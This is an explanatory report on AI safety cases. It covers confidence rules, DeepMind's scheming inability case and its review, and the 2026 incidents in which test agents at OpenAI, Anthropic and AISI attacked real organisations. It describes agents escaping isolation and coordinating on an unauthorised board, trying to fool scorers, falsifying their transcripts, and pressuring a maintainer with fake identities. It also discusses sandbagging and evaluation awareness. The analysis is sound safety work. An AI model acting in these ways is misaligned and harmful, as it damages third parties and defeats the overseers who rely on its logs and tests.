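Assurance 2.0 has used a cautious rule, the sum of doubts, for estimating confidence. Under this rule, the doubt about a claim equals the total of the doubts about the claims beneath it, including any side-claim. Bloomfield and colleagues describe the rule as the default, and users can adjust the result if they disagree with it.

The chance that at least one of several claims is false is never more than the sum of their separate chances of being false, whether or not the doubts are independent. Anyone who needs all the claims to be true can therefore use the sum as an upper limit on that chance.

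For M, adding the doubts gives 20% + 5% = 25% after the report, but the chance that both legs fail is 1%. The 25% is an upper limit on the chance that at least one leg fails, and the failure of one leg isn't enough to cause the harm. Under this rule, the developer could even improve the result from 25% to 20% by deleting the safeguards leg from the case.

When either leg alone would be enough to support the claim, the smaller of the two doubts is a cautious upper limit on the combined doubt, because both legs can't fail together more often than the stronger one fails. For M, this limit would be 5%. It doesn't require an estimate of how likely M is to be capable, which is useful when people disagree about how much the log should count.

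### Dempster's rule and the two doctors

Some methods for calculating confidence use Dempster–Shafer theory, in which a source of evidence can leave part of its belief uncommitted. A tester might put 70% on "M is incapable", 10% on "M is capable" and leave 20% open. Dempster's rule combines two such sources in three steps. It multiplies every belief from one source by every belief from the other, discards the products that contradict each other, and scales up the rest until they add up to 100%. In symbols, the combined belief in A is

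m(A) = [sum of m₁(B) × m₂(C) over all B and C that overlap exactly in A] / (1 − K)

where K is the total that the rule has discarded.

Lotfi Zadeh showed how Dempster's rule can go wrong when sources disagree strongly. In his example, two doctors examine a patient. One gives meningitis a 99% chance and a brain tumour 1%. The other gives concussion a 99% chance and a brain tumour 1%. The tumour is the only diagnosis they share, and the rule multiplies their probabilities for it to get 1% × 1% = 0.01%. It then discards the other 99.99% and scales the 0.01% up to 100%. The combined result is certainty that the patient has a brain tumour, which both doctors thought very unlikely.

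Such a strong disagreement between the doctors is good evidence that at least one of them is unreliable, but the rule discards that evidence before it calculates the answer. The result is defensible if both doctors are entirely reliable, because each completely ruled out the other's main diagnosis, which leaves a tumour as the only possibility.

The same rule gives a much more reasonable summary of what the doctors know if each leaves a little belief uncommitted. For example, if each doctor is 89% sure of their own main diagnosis, gives a tumour 1%, and leaves 10% uncommitted, the rule gives about 47% to meningitis, 47% to concussion and 1% to a tumour, with the remaining 5% uncommitted.

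M's developer could make the same mistake. Suppose it reads the tests as 99% for "M cannot do this at all" and 1% for "M can do this only with a person's help". It reads the log as 99% for "M can do this alone" and 1% for "M can do this only with a person's help". Dempster's rule would assign 100% to "M can do this only with a person's help". The inability claim, which is about intrusions without human help, would look secure because the tests and the log conflicted so strongly.

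### The NASA critique and the replies to it

Graydon and Holloway, who carried out their 2016 study at NASA, looked for such failures in proposed methods for calculating confidence. Six of their twelve methods used Dempster–Shafer theory or a close relative. To make the tests fair, they mostly altered the examples that the methods' own inventors had published. (They did not count Littlewood and Wright's model among the twelve, because it was not a proposal for assessing real safety cases.)

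One of their counter-examples is an argument that a system is safe because engineers have dealt with 21 hazards. A method based on Dempster–Shafer theory rated the support for this claim at 0.801 out of 1. When Graydon and Holloway added a record of the system in operation that counted strongly against safety, the rating fell only to 0.777, because the good evidence about the other hazards outweighed it. They found that six of the twelve methods could hide missing or contrary evidence in this way. With a method like this, the customer's log might barely change the rating of M's safety case if the case contained enough other well-supported claims.

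The same method's rating also depended on how the engineers grouped the hazards, which should not matter. When the evidence about one hazard was very poor, the rating was 0.765 if they listed 21 hazards and 0.079 if they merged 19 of them into one, even though the system and the evidence about it were the same. In a different method, which used Bayesian networks, if an analyst's confidence that the list of hazards was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.1%, confidence in the system's safety would fall only from 90% to 86%.

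Graydon and Holloway accept that the methods could be accurate in most cases and fail only in unusual ones, but they say somebody would have to show this by studying typical analysts and arguments. They also anticipate the argument that people need some way to assess confidence and that an imperfect number is better than nothing. They reply that a number can look more trustworthy than the judgement behind it, so people may rely on it too much. They do not claim that the underlying theories of probability are wrong.

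The evidence in favour of the methods was weak. In one survey, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that a method would make assessments more accurate, and the other eight were neutral. But the experts had only seen a presentation about the method and had no data on whether it worked.

*Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* (Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues, 2025) lists three later attempts to answer the criticism, made from 2019 to 2022, including one by Bloomfield and Rushby. According to the paper, Bloomfield and Rushby avoid much of the problem by relying less on calculated confidence. They first require the argument to be logically sound, and they mostly put probabilities inside the claims themselves, as in "the system fails less than once in a thousand years". Calculated confidence can still help people see which uncertainties matter most. This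 approach reduces the danger of misleading totals, but people still have to judge whether the evidence supports the probability in the claim.

Hafver and colleagues take no side on the older methods, but they object that a number does not show how much its author knew, and that this information is lost as the number passes up the argument. They would call a claim true or false only if the knowledge behind it is strong, and "uncertain" otherwise. One condition for strong knowledge is that the evidence points consistently in one direction. M's inability claim would fail that condition as soon as the developer took the log seriously. The developer would then have to mark the claim as uncertain unless it could justify treating the claim as an assumption.

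They have not yet tested their method on real cases. They note that someone could turn their rules into a probability calculation, but advise against it because the results would look more precise than the knowledge behind them. That worry is reasonable for a figure like M's 10%, since a real developer would have to guess most of the inputs. But their method would rate M's top claim as uncertain whether or not the safeguards had reacted to the intrusion, even though this changes the risk tenfold in the example.

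## Google DeepMind's scheming inability case and its external review

In May 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Mary Phuong and colleagues argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. They also listed reasons why they might be wrong and left them unresolved. Unlike the doubts in the invented Model M example, these had no numbers attached, so their effect on the risk cannot be calculated.

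Outside reviewers concluded in April 2026 that nobody could accept the remaining risks while such doubts were unresolved. Four months later, a new team that included two of the reviewers reused the case for a fictional robotics company. Its version had 17 unresolved doubts, which the team did not regard as a sign that the case would fail.

### Two abilities the model would need

Phuong and colleagues claim that a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause severe harm inside the company. It would need stealth, the ability to evade oversight unnoticed, at the level of the most skilled humans. It would also need at least basic situational awareness, the ability to work out facts about its own setting and use them. They claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these. If severe harm requires both, the case holds even if one set of tests is wrong.

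Phuong and colleagues set the required level of stealth by comparing an AI with employees. They reason that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill to do the same.

This makes the case less of a pure inability argument than it looks. A pure inability argument would have to hold without any oversight, but DeepMind claims only that its model could not get past DeepMind's oversight.

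### What the tests found

*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model, gives results from tests in which the model had 50 attempts at each of 5 stealth challenges and 11 situational awareness challenges. In one stealth challenge, the model handles customer support tickets and can resolve more of them by cheating, if an overseer doesn't catch it.

The model had low success rates on three of the stealth challenges. It succeeded about 44% of the time on Decision Sabotage and about 35% on Oversight Pattern, which Google describes as similar to human performance.

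Many of the situational awareness challenges test whether the model notices that it has to change its own settings to finish a task, such as turning off a filter for swear words to write an angry email. The model never succeeded on 8 of the 11 challenges. Its best result was 42%, on a challenge where it had to give itself access to more tools. By the rule of three, 50 failures in a row put the success rate on a task below about 6%, if the rule's assumptions hold.

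Google concluded that the model had not reached its first warning level for misalignment. A model reaches that level when Google can no longer rule out that, without extra safeguards, it might significantly undermine human control. Google answered this question with a plain "No", but answered "Likely no" on whether the model could greatly speed up AI research. An outside group that tested a preview version also judged the model not capable enough to cause catastrophic harm by scheming.

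### The doubts DeepMind listed itself

The reviewers' list of defeaters has 20 entries, and they mark ten of these as doubts that DeepMind had already raised. Five of the ten concern oversight:

- A model might have a narrow superhuman skill, such as coding, and do harm that its overseers cannot recognise.
- It might act faster than people can respond.
- It might have more opportunities to cause harm than an employee has, and so need less stealth.
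- Staff might check its work less carefully than a colleague's, especially if it writes a lot of code.
- Economic pressure might lead the developer to use weaker oversight.

The other five concern the tests. Both sets of challenges may be too hard or too specific to reveal the abilities that matter. Both may also understate what the model can do, because of poor elicitation, sandbagging or the model's awareness that it is being tested. The human scores that DeepMind used for comparison were few and noisy.

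The doubts about oversight seem more damaging. If they are correct, a model would need less stealth, so one that is worse at stealth than the best humans might still be dangerous even if every test result is accurate.

DeepMind called its doubts important but expected the case to hold in the near future, including for immediate successor models within four months. The reviewers pointed out that planning, creativity and understanding other minds make a model more useful, so DeepMind is working to improve some of the abilities whose absence is supposed to make the model safe.

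### The review and its counter-examples

Six people carried out the review, which they published as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Each spent about one day a week on it for three months, for a total of roughly four person-months. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the top claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. They used Assurance 2.0, which one of the reviewers, Robin Bloomfield, co-invented.

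The external reviewers first had to decide what the case covered. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers set their own threshold for a single incident: losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant deployment within DeepMind alone or across all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees.

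The external reviewers' main logical objection is that a model might cause severe harm with only stealth or only situational awareness. A model without situational awareness might find everything it needs to know in its instructions, and one without stealth might persuade staff to relax their oversight. If either ability is enough, DeepMind has to show that the model lacks both, and the results on Decision Sabotage and Oversight Pattern become much harder to reconcile with its safety case.

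The reviewers also found little evidence for the comparison with employees. DeepMind's diagram lists "threat modelling and examples" as support for the claim that people under default oversight cannot cause severe harm, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of reasoning. They offered two counter-examples. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that disrupted 8.5 million Windows systems and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

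The CrowdStrike outage refutes the claim as DeepMind worded it, but Knight Capital's loss does not, because it was less than half of the reviewers' own threshold. Both were accidents, whereas the case is about sabotage. A saboteur, unlike someone who makes an honest mistake, has to find a harmful change and make it look innocent. Still, the examples show that a single bad change can get past ordinary controls and do enormous damage. This makes it harder to believe that a saboteur would need the stealth of the most skilled humans, though it doesn't show how much stealth would be enough.

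In an appendix, the reviewers briefly mention the French bank Société Générale, where a trader hid unauthorised positions from his employer. That case is probably a better match because the concealment was deliberate.

### Weighing the tests

Two of the reviewers weighed DeepMind's test results using the reasoning behind likelihood ratios. They used verbal grades rather than publishing ratios, because they thought the inputs were too subjective and the tests too closely related.

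| Claim | Support from the evidence |
|---|---|
| The stealth tasks reflect the stealth needed for real scheming | Moderate |
| The model does worse than humans on the stealth tasks | Moderate |
| The model lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
| The model fails the situational awareness tasks | Moderate |
| A model that fails those tasks lacks basic situational awareness | Weak |
| The model lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weak |

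The evidence is stronger for what the model did in the tests than for what it could do once deployed. A deployed model may have memory, extra tools and information from earlier sessions, which could give it some of the awareness or stealth it lacked in the tests.

The model's poor results on two of the stealth tasks support DeepMind's case. One task requires the model to cover its tracks and the other requires it to get past a monitoring system, and a model with strong, general stealth abilities should have done better on both. Failure on a third task, which involves long-term strategy, is weaker evidence because it could just as easily come from poor planning.

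Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests require the model to realise that it must edit a configuration file, so the reviewers count only about three distinct tests. Model M's 300 attempts are also less varied than their number suggests.

The two reviewers who weighed the evidence found that doing so forced them to examine it carefully, but that the results "were not directly useful". They recommend the weighing only if time permits. The grades are therefore the structured opinion of two people rather than measurements. The distinction between the tested tasks and real use is still convincing because the reasons for it are easy to check.

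### Three counter-cases

The reviewers also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case has not established its conclusion. In them, the reviewers do not claim that the model will cause severe harm.

In the first counter-case, the reviewers challenge the use of test results. They raise six objections and regard any one as sufficient if it is strong enough. One is that DeepMind acknowledged that the model might be sandbagging but offered no argument to rule this out. Another is that the tests measure only actions, so they can't distinguish a model that lacks situational awareness from one that has it but doesn't act on it. A third is that safety-critical systems typically have to be shown to have failure probabilities of around one in a billion, which nobody can do by testing a system from the outside. This third objection is sound, but it would defeat any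 inability case that relies mainly on behavioural tests, however good the tests.

The second objection is to DeepMind's reliance on human oversight. DeepMind described this oversight only in the abstract. People who review a machine's work get tired, come under time pressure and learn to trust it too much. AI systems may also help write the software that later monitors them, in which case the oversight is no longer independent.

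In the third, the reviewers argue that testing the product is never enough by itself, and that a developer must also show that it controls changes to the model, protects its testing software from interference, and has people with the authority to stop a release. These demands are reasonable for a deployment decision, but a research paper about a set of tests could hardly meet them.

### Why the reviewers would not accept the remaining risk

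DeepMind expected the case to hold despite its listed doubts, so the reviewers assumed that DeepMind had accepted those doubts as residual risks. DeepMind had not estimated the risks or explained why they were acceptable. The reviewers concluded that residual risks "cannot be accepted" if a case has unmitigated defeaters.

Taken literally, this rule would make it impossible to accept any residual risk, since an accepted risk is a defeater that remains. The reviewers give a milder rule in an appendix. They ask developers to quantify the risk from each unresolved defeater and justify accepting it, and say that a case with neither mitigation nor this justification cannot support a deployment. DeepMind's case fails this rule too, so the verdict doesn't depend on the stricter wording.

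The reviewers applied the standard for a deployment decision, but they could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to make one or had published it as research. In its September 2025 safety framework, Google describes its warning levels for misalignment as exploratory and illustrative, and sets no explicit criteria for them on accepting risk. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), from that November, still calls the approach exploratory. This suggests that the reviewers may have held a research paper to a standard it was never meant to meet.

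But Google relied on tests of this kind in *Gemini 2.5*, which cites the model's limited situational awareness as evidence that the risk of severe harm is low. DeepMind's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro also cites the safety case. The reviewers' objections to the tests therefore apply to Google's official finding, whatever the purpose of the paper.

The review provides only limited evidence that its method works. At the outset, each reviewer read the case alone and listed initial doubts, which already included many of the problems that the later analysis developed. The reviewers had studied Assurance 2.0 the week before, which may have helped, but nobody compared their work with that of a team using another method. They say that if they had been in closer contact with DeepMind, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information.

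The reviewers do not report what DeepMind said about their draft. Later work on Gemini models is relevant to some of the open doubts but does not respond to the review. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes an attempt to measure what models tend to do, whereas Phuong and colleagues tested what models can do. Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated scenarios, and Gemini 3 models showed notably more scheming-related reasoning than Gemini 2.5. The models sometimes recognised that a scenario was a test, and this usually made them act more safely. DeepMind had listed this evaluation awareness as a possible problem in 2025, and it makes good behaviour in tests less reassuring.

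Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than Gemini 3 Pro on Google's misalignment tests. According to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google judged the model too inconsistent to reach the warning level but gave no details, so outsiders cannot tell how close it came to that level.

### The same case at an imaginary robotics company

In August 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues tried to reuse DeepMind's case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. Stephen Barrett had led the earlier review. The team imagined a company, RobotCorp, that makes robots that share a workspace with people, for example in car factories. RobotCorp wants a coding agent that runs on Gemini 2.5 to write some of its robot software.

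DeepMind's case was a poor fit for RobotCorp. It covered use inside Google, and customers who buy the model do not get Google's oversight. The reviewers had set the threshold for severe harm at $1 billion, whereas RobotCorp considers any death or any loss above $10 million unacceptable. The team first considered relying on DeepMind's argument but soon found defeaters that it could not resolve.

The team therefore added other safeguards. To show that scheming would not lead to harm through the robots' software, the new case relies on the inability argument taken from DeepMind, oversight of the code the agent writes, and physical limits on the robots that work even if the code is bad. The top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months.

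The table of defeaters for this case has 18 entries. Eleven concern inability, four concern control and three concern the structure of the case. Seventeen are still active, and one is inactive because the team withdrew the assumption it applied to.

Barrett and colleagues say that each of these open defeaters shows where the team needs more evidence or a better argument, and is not evidence that the case will fail. They add that many of the defeaters would be fatal to an inability argument alone but matter less here, because the case relies heavily on other safeguards.

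### What separates the two judgments

The two cases differ mainly in the decision each has to support. The reviewers asked whether DeepMind's case could justify deploying a model. The RobotCorp team also began by trying to justify deployment but found that it could not, so its managers now have to decide only whether to pay for more work on the safeguards and the evidence. They can reverse that decision later, and the team says explicitly that its case does not show the agent is safe to deploy.

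An open defeater is much less of a problem for a decision to keep investigating. An unexamined log might be reason enough for Model M's developer to delay the release, but the developer could still sensibly fund better safeguards or another round of tests.

The cases also differ in structure. DeepMind's conclusion depends entirely on its inability argument, while RobotCorp's case has two other legs. The claim that fatal doubts matter less when other safeguards exist relies on a probabilistic reading of separate legs. The team also uses Assurance 2.0, whose stricter rules do not allow that reading. The team plans to remove the inability leg from future versions, which would resolve the conflict.

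The other safeguards are not yet strong enough to support the argument, though. Two of the three open defeaters in the control category are rated "High" severity. One is that the agent may act faster than its overseers can respond, and the other is that the parts of the code oversight may share a weakness that makes them all fail together. The team has not yet gathered the evidence for the new safeguards.

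The team allows a 1 in 40,000 chance of harm from scheming by any route, but its claim about the robots' software already uses all of that allowance, leaving none for harm that the agent might do directly to the company's own systems. The team admits that it has not yet divided the allowance between the two.

One warning sign in the team's method is that authors acknowledge doubts in one part of a case and neutralise them in another. The team reports finding no such problem, but its remark that fatal doubts matter less because of other safeguards comes close, since those safeguards are still unproven. This is probably harmless for a funding decision, but the same remark in a deployment case would need evidence that the safeguards work.

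The two judgments are more compatible than they look. In August, Barrett and Bloomfield still regarded DeepMind's doubts as unacceptable and its case as unsound, but they found a decision that did not depend on that case.

Barrett and colleagues think customers would benefit from a genuine inability case, one that assumes nothing about oversight. But they doubt that developers will be able to write one for the most capable models, because OpenAI's agents showed stealth and situational awareness in a 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

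## How reports from real use reopen a safety judgment

Barrett and colleagues had to judge DeepMind's argument in light of an attack that happened more than a year after DeepMind published it. Contrary evidence often appears after a safety case is finished, and someone then has to work out which parts of the case it affects. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all had to do this within a few weeks, after AI agents in cyber tests took unauthorised action against real organisations and people.

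### From a report to a list of open claims

Developers can use eliminative argumentation and Assurance 2.0 to record a doubt that someone has already stated. With a report like the customer's log about Model M, much of the developer's work is finding out what the doubt is before recording it.

The developer first checks its own records of the session to confirm that the event happened and to find out which version of M the customer used, with which tools, and with how much human help. If a person did the hard steps, the inability claim still stands, but the log is evidence that M helps people break into networks, which may contradict another claim in the case.

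Next, the developer decides whether the report counts against a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference. A genuine, unaided intrusion would rebut the inability claim. It would also undercut the inference that M lacks a capability because it failed the tests, since the suite had missed a capability that M has.

The developer therefore has to look for every other claim that depends on the same inference, which is probably the easiest step to skip. Suppose it used the same prompts and tools to test M for a second dangerous capability, with the same illustrative figures of a 20% starting chance that M has the capability and a 10% chance that the suite misses it if M does. M again failed every attempt, which lowered the chance that it has the second capability to 2.4%. If the developer concludes from a genuine log that its setup would miss that capability 40% of the time, the chance rises to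 about 9%, even though nobody has reported anything about the second capability.

The developer should then record all the affected claims in the case as open, each with a deadline and the name of the person responsible for resolving it. Without a deadline, the developer can call a doubt "under investigation" for as long as M is on sale.

METR proposed a similar process for AI companies in July 2026. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. It also wants investigators to ask what "motives" led an agent to misbehave and how training and deployment produced them. The question of motives doesn't arise when an engineer investigates a cracked pipe, but it was the hardest one to answer in the 2026 incidents.

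### Monitoring tied to claims

A developer that relies on customer reports will learn only what customers notice and choose to report, so safety engineers attach measurements to the claims in a safety case. Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on self-driving cars, uses the term safety performance indicator (SPI) for a metric that is tied to a particular claim and has a threshold. If the metric crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt.

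M's safeguards leg depends on the claim that the safeguards fail against at most 5% of intrusions. Suppose the developer stages 200 attacks a week and reopens the claim whenever 17 or more get through (again, the numbers are illustrative). If the true failure rate is 5%, this rule will cause a false alarm in about 2% of weeks. If the rate is 10%, the alarm will go off in about 79% of weeks, so the developer will probably learn of the problem within two weeks. But if M's own attacks are harder to stop than the staged ones, the count may stay below 17 even though the claim is false.

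For an inability claim, an unverified report could start an investigation, and a single verified one could reopen the claim.

*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Carmen Cârlan and colleagues, proposes building such indicators into the safety case. Software monitors the indicators and, when one crosses its threshold, identifies the claims that need review. The paper illustrates the idea with a template for a case about offensive cyber capabilities. The software can speed up the search for affected claims, but only if someone has already recorded what each claim depends on. People still have to decide what the new evidence means.

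### What the law requires

The legal duty closest to reopening a safety case is in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories write a Model Report for each model, in which they justify accepting its risks. They must update it if they have "reasonable grounds to believe" that the justification "has been materially undermined". The Code's examples include serious incidents and near misses involving the model or a similar one, and developments that make the developer's tests less valid. The developer could therefore have to update M's report because of a credible log before anyone has been harmed, though it would have to judge whether the log materially undermined its justification.

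The Code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. For a serious cybersecurity breach, the initial report is due within five days of the company learning that its model was involved.

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires a developer to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. Three of its four categories require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

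New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, shortens the deadline to 72 hours. In the version the legislature passed in 2025, the 72 hours also began once a developer had facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident had occurred. A rule like that matters for evidence such as the customer's log, which could be credible for weeks before anyone confirms it. Both states' reporting rules require the developer to inform officials, but neither requires it to revise its safety argument.

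### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face confirmed that it had been attacked before it knew whose model was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the company disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, and that OpenAI came forward five days later. By then Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), but it still did not know which model was behind them. OpenAI attributed the attack to a combination of models that included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one it had not released. Even a victim with excellent evidence of an attack can depend on the developer to search its own records and identify the model.

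This attack contradicted the claim that the agents were contained. OpenAI had been running them on ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws, in an environment that was supposed to keep them isolated. OpenAI already had reasons to doubt that isolation. According to its technical report, in May agents used an internal system in unexpected ways to communicate with one another, and in early July they compromised the same system and caused an outage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs or failed to act on them.

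The May event was enough to rebut the claim that agents could not communicate. Under the procedure above, OpenAI would have marked that claim open in May, along with the safety of every test that relied on it, even tests in which nothing had gone wrong.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest outside account. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Some of the benchmark's tasks were impossible to complete as intended, and the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually been given one of these.

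METR's findings also changed the explanation. In July, Fortune (2026) had reported that the agents were looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. If the agents had only been looking for answers, OpenAI could have reduced the danger by storing the answers elsewhere. But agents that try to deceive whatever is grading them have a reason to interfere with many other systems.

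They had also researched how to alter the records of their own actions. METR found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. This falsification is an undermining defeater for any claim that rests on reading transcripts, and to some extent for METR's own findings. It is also the part of the incident that comes closest to meeting California's definition, though it is debatable whether a few small falsifications demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk.

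METR's investigation had other limits. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although METR says the report points out every redaction that was important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for its experiments.

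OpenAI paused some of its training afterwards. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's internal monitoring for misaligned agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. Until OpenAI shows it has fixed them, a safety case should not rely heavily on that monitoring to compensate for the failed isolation.

### Anthropic's three incidents, and a fourth

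OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own cyber tests. In Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, the company said that it had reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, each involving a different organisation:

- Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials from a company and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. It did this over four separate runs.
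- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its infrastructure.
- An internal research model broke into a company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed anything, so if the company had waited for outside reports, it might never have received any.

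These events bear on claims Anthropic had already published. In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that its models had no dangerous coherent goals of their own, based on an alignment assessment, which is a set of tests and audits of how the models behave. It thought any misalignment was limited and depended on context. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 makes the same claim, and NDTV quotes the overall risk as "very low but not negligible". METR (2026) reviewed the Opus 4.6 report in March and disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was. It thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results.

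The incidents make it much harder to call the misalignment limited. They also support METR's objection, which was an undercutting defeater. In September, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. The incidents do not rebut the claim about goals, since Anthropic found no sign that any model was pursuing anything beyond its assigned exercise.

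The September assessment also added a fourth incident. While collecting transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found runs with internet access that its first search had missed. In one, from January, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems. Anthropic already had that transcript when METR questioned the Opus 4.6 assessment in March.

Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other incident of similar severity. The scan found the four known incidents again, which is a useful check on its sensitivity. But a scan that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic already knew how to recognise these four.

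Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It now asks outside testers of models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify that the test environment is sealed, check that each task can be solved, and monitor runs as they happen. It also asks them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of telling a model that it has no access.

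In a letter of 2 September, the US congressman Greg Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not released the logs he had requested or answered his question about how often its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised containers. That question matters more for a safety case because it covers use outside both testing and customer deployments.

### AISI's 122 runs

On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in ten of 122 runs of a cyber challenge with seven models, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm.

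Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions and, apparently, nine of the ten runs. AISI had tested it 43 times, so it misbehaved in about 21% of its runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. These figures are only a rough guide to how likely the behaviour is, because the runs were not independent. Some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

AISI also had to reopen its own decision, made with earlier models, to accept the risk of giving agents open internet access. It admits that it did not revisit this decision quickly enough as models improved. An indicator tied to model capability might have forced an earlier review. AISI had also not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. It is now adding tighter network controls, live monitoring and checks that tasks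 are solvable.

In its September assessment, Anthropic says that Claude never tried to conceal evidence or coordinate with other agents in the four incidents. In AISI's test, however, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone challenged its code, and one agent left public messages offering to work with others. The two accounts are consistent because Anthropic explicitly left out AISI's incident and plans to assess it separately. But a safety case would be wrong to quote Anthropic's statement as a general fact about Mythos 5.

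### How much misconfigured tests explain

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Its prompts had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. The company believed that the models therefore mistook real systems for parts of the exercise.

| | Internet access | Could the agents complete the task as intended? |
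|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Blocked, but agents got round the barrier | Often not |
| Anthropic | Open by mistake | In at least two incidents, the model had trouble reaching its intended target |
| AISI | Open on purpose | Some prompts wrongly suggested that they could not |

The explanation does remove the doubt about whether Anthropic's models had broken out of a sealed environment, because they had not needed to. It can't remove that doubt for OpenAI's agents, and it doesn't explain AISI's incident, where the internet access was deliberate.

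It also does not explain why the models kept going. Anthropic tested this by restarting Mythos 5 from various points in its transcript with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same outputs without the preceding history were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing and withdrew its earlier claim about what Claude had believed.

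Opus 4.7 fits the original explanation even less well. It recognised that its target was a real company and assumed the attack was allowed. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. In July, Anthropic had been somewhat encouraged that the internal research model stopped by itself, but that model continued its attack in most of the later reruns.

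Training may also help explain the real incidents. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems, while Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. Anthropic suspects that rewarded cheating contributed to the real incidents, but has found no single root cause. If it did contribute, better test environments would contain the behaviour without removing its cause.

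Impossible tasks seem to explain more of the events than accidental internet access does. All three organisations' tests included them, although some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed. Customers may also set impossible tasks, such as by asking an agent to repair a server that is switched off or giving it a password that no longer works.

The measured rate of this behaviour also depends on which runs are counted. Anthropic's first review found it in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, across all the Claude models it covered. AISI saw it in about 21% of its Mythos 5 runs. In Anthropic's simulation of the incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The first figure is low mostly because models rarely had both the opportunity and a reason to misbehave, so a developer should not use it to estimate the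 rate for customers who might provide both. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took such actions about 30% of the time in the simulation, but only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

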